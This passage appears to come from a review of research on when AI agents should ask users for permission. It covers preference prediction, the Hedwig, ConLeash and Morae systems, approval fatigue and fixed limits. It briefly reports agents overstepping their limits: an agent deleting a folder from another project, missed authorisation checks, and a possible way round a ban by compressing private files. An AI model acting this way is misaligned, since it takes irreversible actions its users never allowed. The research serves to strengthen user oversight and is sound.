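The researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested it on every question. The combined model was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 84.4% for in-context learning alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone.

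People allowed 69.3% of requests in the test data, so an agent that always shared would have been right that often. The table shows what the reported error rates would mean for 100 decisions with the same mix of answers.

| Method | Shares data the person would refuse | Withholds data the person would share |
|---|---|---|
| Always share | 31 | 0 |
| Model with no past answers | 9 | 24 |
| Model with answers to 1–4 past queries | 8 | 14 |
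| Model with the full history (4–16 queries) | 5 | 10 |

With the full history, an agent making 100 such decisions would get about 15 wrong. In about ten of those, it would withhold something the user was happy to share, which might stall a task. The other five would be unwanted disclosures, which the user can't take back.

With no past answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time. An agent that always shared was right slightly more often but made far more unwanted disclosures. Giving the model one to four past queries raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Each query could involve several types of data, so the model had more past answers than queries.

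The agent could also decide for itself only when the model is confident, and ask the user otherwise. Confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, the agent would decide about 26 itself, get one or two of them wrong, and ask the user about the other 74.

Accuracy also varied a lot between people. The model predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of them, but its accuracy averaged 69.7% for the fifth of people it predicted worst. It was right 49.0% of the time for the participant described earlier whose willingness to share depended heavily on the area of life.

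The model's accuracy also varied by type of data. It was always right about fitness goals but right only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it wrongly refused 87.5% of the requests people would have allowed. An agent relying on it could rarely pay for the hotel without asking. Wu and colleagues suggest not using automatic prediction for the types of data that people disagree about most.

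A more basic limitation is that the test used only "always share" and "never share" answers. It left out the "ask me next time" answers, which made up more than half of all answers in the participant study. The model therefore predicts whether someone will say yes, but not whether they want to be asked. For example, the test would not identify a person who would approve every hotel payment but still wants to see each one first.

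### Adjusting to feedback during use

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that keeps adjusting how often it asks. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted an agent to check with them at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig calculates a score for each action the agent proposes, based on 13 features. These include the size of the change, how much of the project it affects, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. In the team's demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran but appeared in a summary afterwards, and those below 0.20 required the developer's approval.

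Hedwig changes how much weight it gives the features after each decision the developer makes. It becomes less likely to ask about a minor file after the developer approves five edits to it, and more likely to ask about a file that other programs depend on after three denials. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area of the project without erasing what Hedwig has learned about the rest.

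Shukla and colleagues tested this with invented histories of 20 decisions each. A "cautious" developer had denied all changes to a program's public interface, and a "permissive" one had approved 19 of 20 changes of all kinds. Hedwig then did two small programming tasks for each, with 11 file-writing operations in total. Another language model judged that the cautious developer needed to be asked about four operations and the permissive one about none.

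Hedwig asked the cautious developer six times, including all four times the judge considered necessary. It correctly asked the permissive developer less often, but four times was still more than necessary. Shukla and colleagues ran the test only once and have not yet tested Hedwig with real users. Hedwig also doesn't consider whether a change is reversible, which participants in several earlier studies cared about.

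### Extending one approval to similar actions

Suppose a user lets an agent email a product brochure to a customer. The user might be willing to let the agent send that customer anything, might be willing to let it send the brochure to anyone, or might have meant to allow only that one email. Many agents offer an "Always allow" button that applies to the whole email tool. Once the user clicks it, the agent can send any file to any address without asking.

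Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that reuses approvals more narrowly. It sits between the agent and its tools and describes each tool call in four parts:

- *i*, where the information comes from, such as one file, its folder or the whole computer
- *o*, where the information goes, such as the agent's own working memory or the public internet
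- *t*, whether the information is sensitive
- *E*, what the call does, such as reading, writing or deleting

When ConLeash asks for permission, it offers several versions of "always allow" with different scopes. For the brochure, the user can choose which files the agent may attach and who may receive them. Suppose the chosen boundary is (*i*′, *o*′, *t*′, *E*′). A later call runs without a request only if

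*i* ≤ *i*′, *o* ≤ *o*′, *t* ≤ *t*′ and *E* ⊆ *E*′

where ≤ means "no broader than" and ⊆ means that the user has already allowed everything the call does. ConLeash also checks the particular folder or recipient. If the agent later tries to send a tax form to the same customer, or the brochure to a stranger, the call crosses the boundary and ConLeash asks again.

A language model translates each call into these four parts. Fixed logical rules then decide whether the call falls within the boundary, so the same description always leads to the same decision. But if the model describes a call wrongly, the rules can miss that it crosses the boundary or produce an unnecessary request.

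This wouldn't be enough for payments, because none of the four parts is an amount. A user who approves €80 for an electricity company may be happy for the agent to pay the next bill too, but probably not if it is €800. ConLeash also can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today".

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on ConsentBench, a set of 984 mostly artificial sequences of tool calls. ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls run and caught 99.4% of those that crossed a boundary or broke a stated rule. It made every decision correctly in 82.6% of the sequences that used tools from several providers, compared with 96.1% of the others.

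Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, which contained 291 boundary crossings. ConLeash caught 278, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and a permanent "always allow" for each tool caught none. They don't regard auto mode's low figure as a fault, because it looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. Auto mode let this through as an ordinary file operation, while ConLeash flagged it because the user's approval covered only the first project.

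In both tests, Li and colleagues defined what counted as crossing a boundary. The results show that ConLeash applies their definition reliably, but they don't show that the developers wanted to be asked about all 291 actions.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and an ordinary permission request with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They chose a scoped "always allow" in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and the unrestricted version in 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls run because an earlier approval covered them, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it. People seem more willing to make lasting decisions when the options are narrow, but the group was small and most of its members already used agents every day.

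*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of involving users in permission decisions, using three scenarios and three synthetic responders, which are programs that stand in for users. Input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, but no design worked best in every situation. One design turned a single decision into a broader rule, but according to Yan's summary, a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

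Brigham and colleagues give the example of an email asking the agent to forward the details of a family reunion. Sometimes only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. If the user approves the request because it came from a cousin, a rule limited to that cousin is safe, but the agent would still have to ask when an aunt writes. With a rule that covers all relatives, the agent would ask less often but would have to decide who counts as one.

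A broad rule also depends on software sorting actions correctly. Yan's prototype sorts tools into kinds such as spending, sending and deleting, based on their names, descriptions and inputs. On 100 previously unseen tools, it matched human annotators' labels for the main action 90.0% of the time, but for the complete set of actions only 69.0%. The prototype classifies each tool as a whole, so it can't distinguish a harmless use from a risky one. ConLeash can, because it examines the details of each call.

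### Noticing that a choice is open

An agent can sometimes tell that it should ask because the user's request has several reasonable answers. *Morae* describes a web-browsing agent that looks for such moments. Its designers built it for blind and low-vision users, who may not easily notice that the agent has made a choice for them.

In their field study, an earlier agent reported completing 484 tasks, but 182 of those depended on a preference the user hadn't stated. In 107 cases, the request left out something important, such as the date of a flight. In the other 75, several options fitted the request equally well, as when a user asked for the cheapest sparkling water and several flavors had the same price. For 95% of the ambiguous cases discussed in follow-up interviews, participants said they hadn't realised there were several options.

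At each step, Morae checks whether the request is ambiguous by writing questions and answering them using the request, the web page and its previous actions. If it finds an ambiguity, it keeps looking until it has enough information for the user to choose, then pauses and presents the options. For example, when a user asks for the cheapest drink, Morae should sort the results by price before asking about flavors.

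The team tested Morae on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. A pause counted as correct only if it came at the exact step the team had marked. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary pauses that the agent made.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to pause when a choice is unclear | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% |
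| Morae | 59.7% | 69.8% |

About four in ten of Morae's pauses were wrong, and it missed three in ten of the necessary ones. An agent that was simply told to pause missed many more, so telling an agent to ask when unsure may do little to help it notice when it should be unsure. Morae also completed fewer of the tasks that needed no pause, 44.8% compared with Operator's 55.5%. Both agents relied on models that are now well behind the best available, so current agents may do considerably better.

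Ten blind and low-vision people then used three agents on shopping, calendar and document tasks. All ten preferred Morae. With Morae, they made an average of 4.03 choices that matched their preferences, compared with 2.98 with Operator, although tasks took longer (129 seconds compared with 87). One participant was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought others might want more pauses, and suggested that users set the level themselves.

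Morae decides whether to ask by looking for ambiguity, not by weighing an action's consequences. The email that the students in *Assistant or Actor?* regretted had a clear recipient and purpose, so an agent that checked only for ambiguity could have sent it without pausing. Morae may also pause over the flavor of a drink when the user doesn't mind which one they get. Morae's team proposes replacing the yes-or-no decision to pause with a score and having the agent ask more readily before payments than before scrolling.

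### Judging from the task and general norms

When someone first uses an agent, it has no past approvals to learn from, but it can still judge whether an action fits the task and whether most people would object to it. Auto mode largely works this way, as did the automated reviewer in Yan's experiment. This approach is useful for actions that almost anyone would want to stop, but it can't reveal that a particular user is unusually cautious.

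Shukla and colleagues also gave the two programming tasks to Claude Code without telling it anything about the developer. It didn't ask about any of the four changes that the judge thought the cautious developer would want to review. When they added the cautious developer's preferences to its instructions, it asked about two of the four. The two it missed were changes to function signatures (the inputs a function accepts), which the instructions explicitly told it to ask about. These results exclude Claude Code's built-in permission requests, which appeared regardless of the developer's preferences.

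A fair test of judgment has to count both missed requests (under-escalation) and unnecessary ones (over-escalation). Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score by always asking, if only missed requests count, or by never asking, if only unnecessary ones do. The three tests described above count both errors, and the last column of the table shows where each test got its correct answers.

| Test | System | Necessary stops caught | Stops that were necessary | Source of the correct answers |
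|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morae's web tasks (2025) | Morae | 69.8% | 59.7% | Researchers' annotations |
| Morae's web tasks (2025) | Operator | 59.1% | 58.7% | Researchers' annotations |
| ConsentBench (2026) | ConLeash | 99.4% | 97.9% | A simulation of the consent rules |
| Hedwig's cautious developer (2026) | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 | A language model |
| Hedwig's cautious developer (2026) | Claude Code with written preferences | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | A language model |

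These percentages can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differ so much. ConLeash scores highest on a benchmark built around the boundaries it enforces, while Morae had to find the right moment on live websites. The correct answers in these tests never came from the person using the agent. DelegationBench comes closer because three students judged its scenarios, but even their majority view may differ from what a particular user expects.

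Ambiguous instructions are also hard for automated review. Yan reports that automated permission systems tested on AmPermBench, a 2026 benchmark that used deliberately ambiguous prompts, missed some actions that exceeded the user's authorisation.

### What an approval is evidence of

The main objection to learning from past approvals is that they may reflect fatigue or a mistake rather than what people want, as Salerno and colleagues warned. Some of Yan's participants approved things they had earlier said an assistant should never do, and an agent that learned from those approvals couldn't tell which participants had changed their minds.

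Suppose an agent asks five times about a kind of action that the user objects to. As in the previous section, *d* is the chance that a user who objects will refuse when asked. If each decision is independent, the chance that this user approves all five requests is (1 − *d*)⁵.

| Chance of refusing an unwanted action (*d*) | Chance of five approvals in a row |
|---|---|
| 60%, as in the earlier example | 1% |
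| 17%, as early in Anthropic's test | 39% |
| 5%, as late in Anthropic's test | 77% |

Five approvals are good evidence that a user doesn't mind an action if the user is attentive, but almost no evidence if the user has answered 50 requests that day. An agent that counts both equally will learn the loosest limits from the users who pay the least attention.

This could happen with Hedwig, which infers that a developer wants fewer requests once they have approved at least 90% of actions. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Code users approve at least 93% of permission requests on average, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read the requests. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help it discount hasty approvals. Shukla and colleagues' test can't show whether it does, because the invented developers in it always followed their own preferences.

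Mistakes in what an agent has learned can also be hard to detect. Once the agent stops asking about a kind of action, the user can no longer refuse it in advance, so the record will contain new evidence of a mistake only if the user notices the action afterwards and objects.

### Confirmed rules, low confidence and fixed limits

Yan suggests that an agent use repeated approvals to propose a narrow rule, which takes effect only if the user confirms it. For example, after the user approves several messages to one person, the agent could offer to stop asking about messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. The user then deliberately decides how to handle future messages, and a mistake affects only one recipient.

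*AC4A* (2026) describes a system that drafts such rules from ordinary language. If the user writes that the agent may look at the calendar for July, the system produces a formal permission that the user can edit before it takes effect. But the user has to keep track of overlapping permissions, since removing one does not revoke access that another still grants.

Asking a user to confirm a rule is also a permission request, though, and people can approve it carelessly. Before Li and colleagues' user study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss requests. A narrow rule limits the damage from a careless confirmation but doesn't prevent one.

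Having the agent ask the user when its confidence is low helps in unfamiliar situations. It helps less with approval fatigue, because a model trained on hundreds of careless approvals will predict the next one with high confidence. In Wu and colleagues' test, the confidence threshold that gave 94.4% accuracy also sent almost three-quarters of decisions back to the user. A lower threshold would reduce the interruptions, but the agent would make more mistakes.

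For actions the user can't reverse, a designer can set limits that no number of approvals will loosen. Hedwig checks these limits before it uses its learned score. For example, a developer can forbid all changes to a live application's settings or require approval for each one. ConLeash blocks any action that breaks a rule the user has stated, even if an earlier approval would have covered it. It also tracks sensitive information through several steps, so an agent can't get around a ban on emailing private files by compressing them first.

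These limits work only if someone states them and the software interprets them correctly. Participants in Li and colleagues' study wrote 48 rules in their own words, and ConLeash enforced 45 of them correctly. It failed on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos", which leaves unclear whether the agent may look at the photos or copy them. Users who never think to write a rule depend on the defaults. A default that requires approval before permanent deletion would protect someone who has approved 100 harmless file edits and never considered that the next action might be a deletion.
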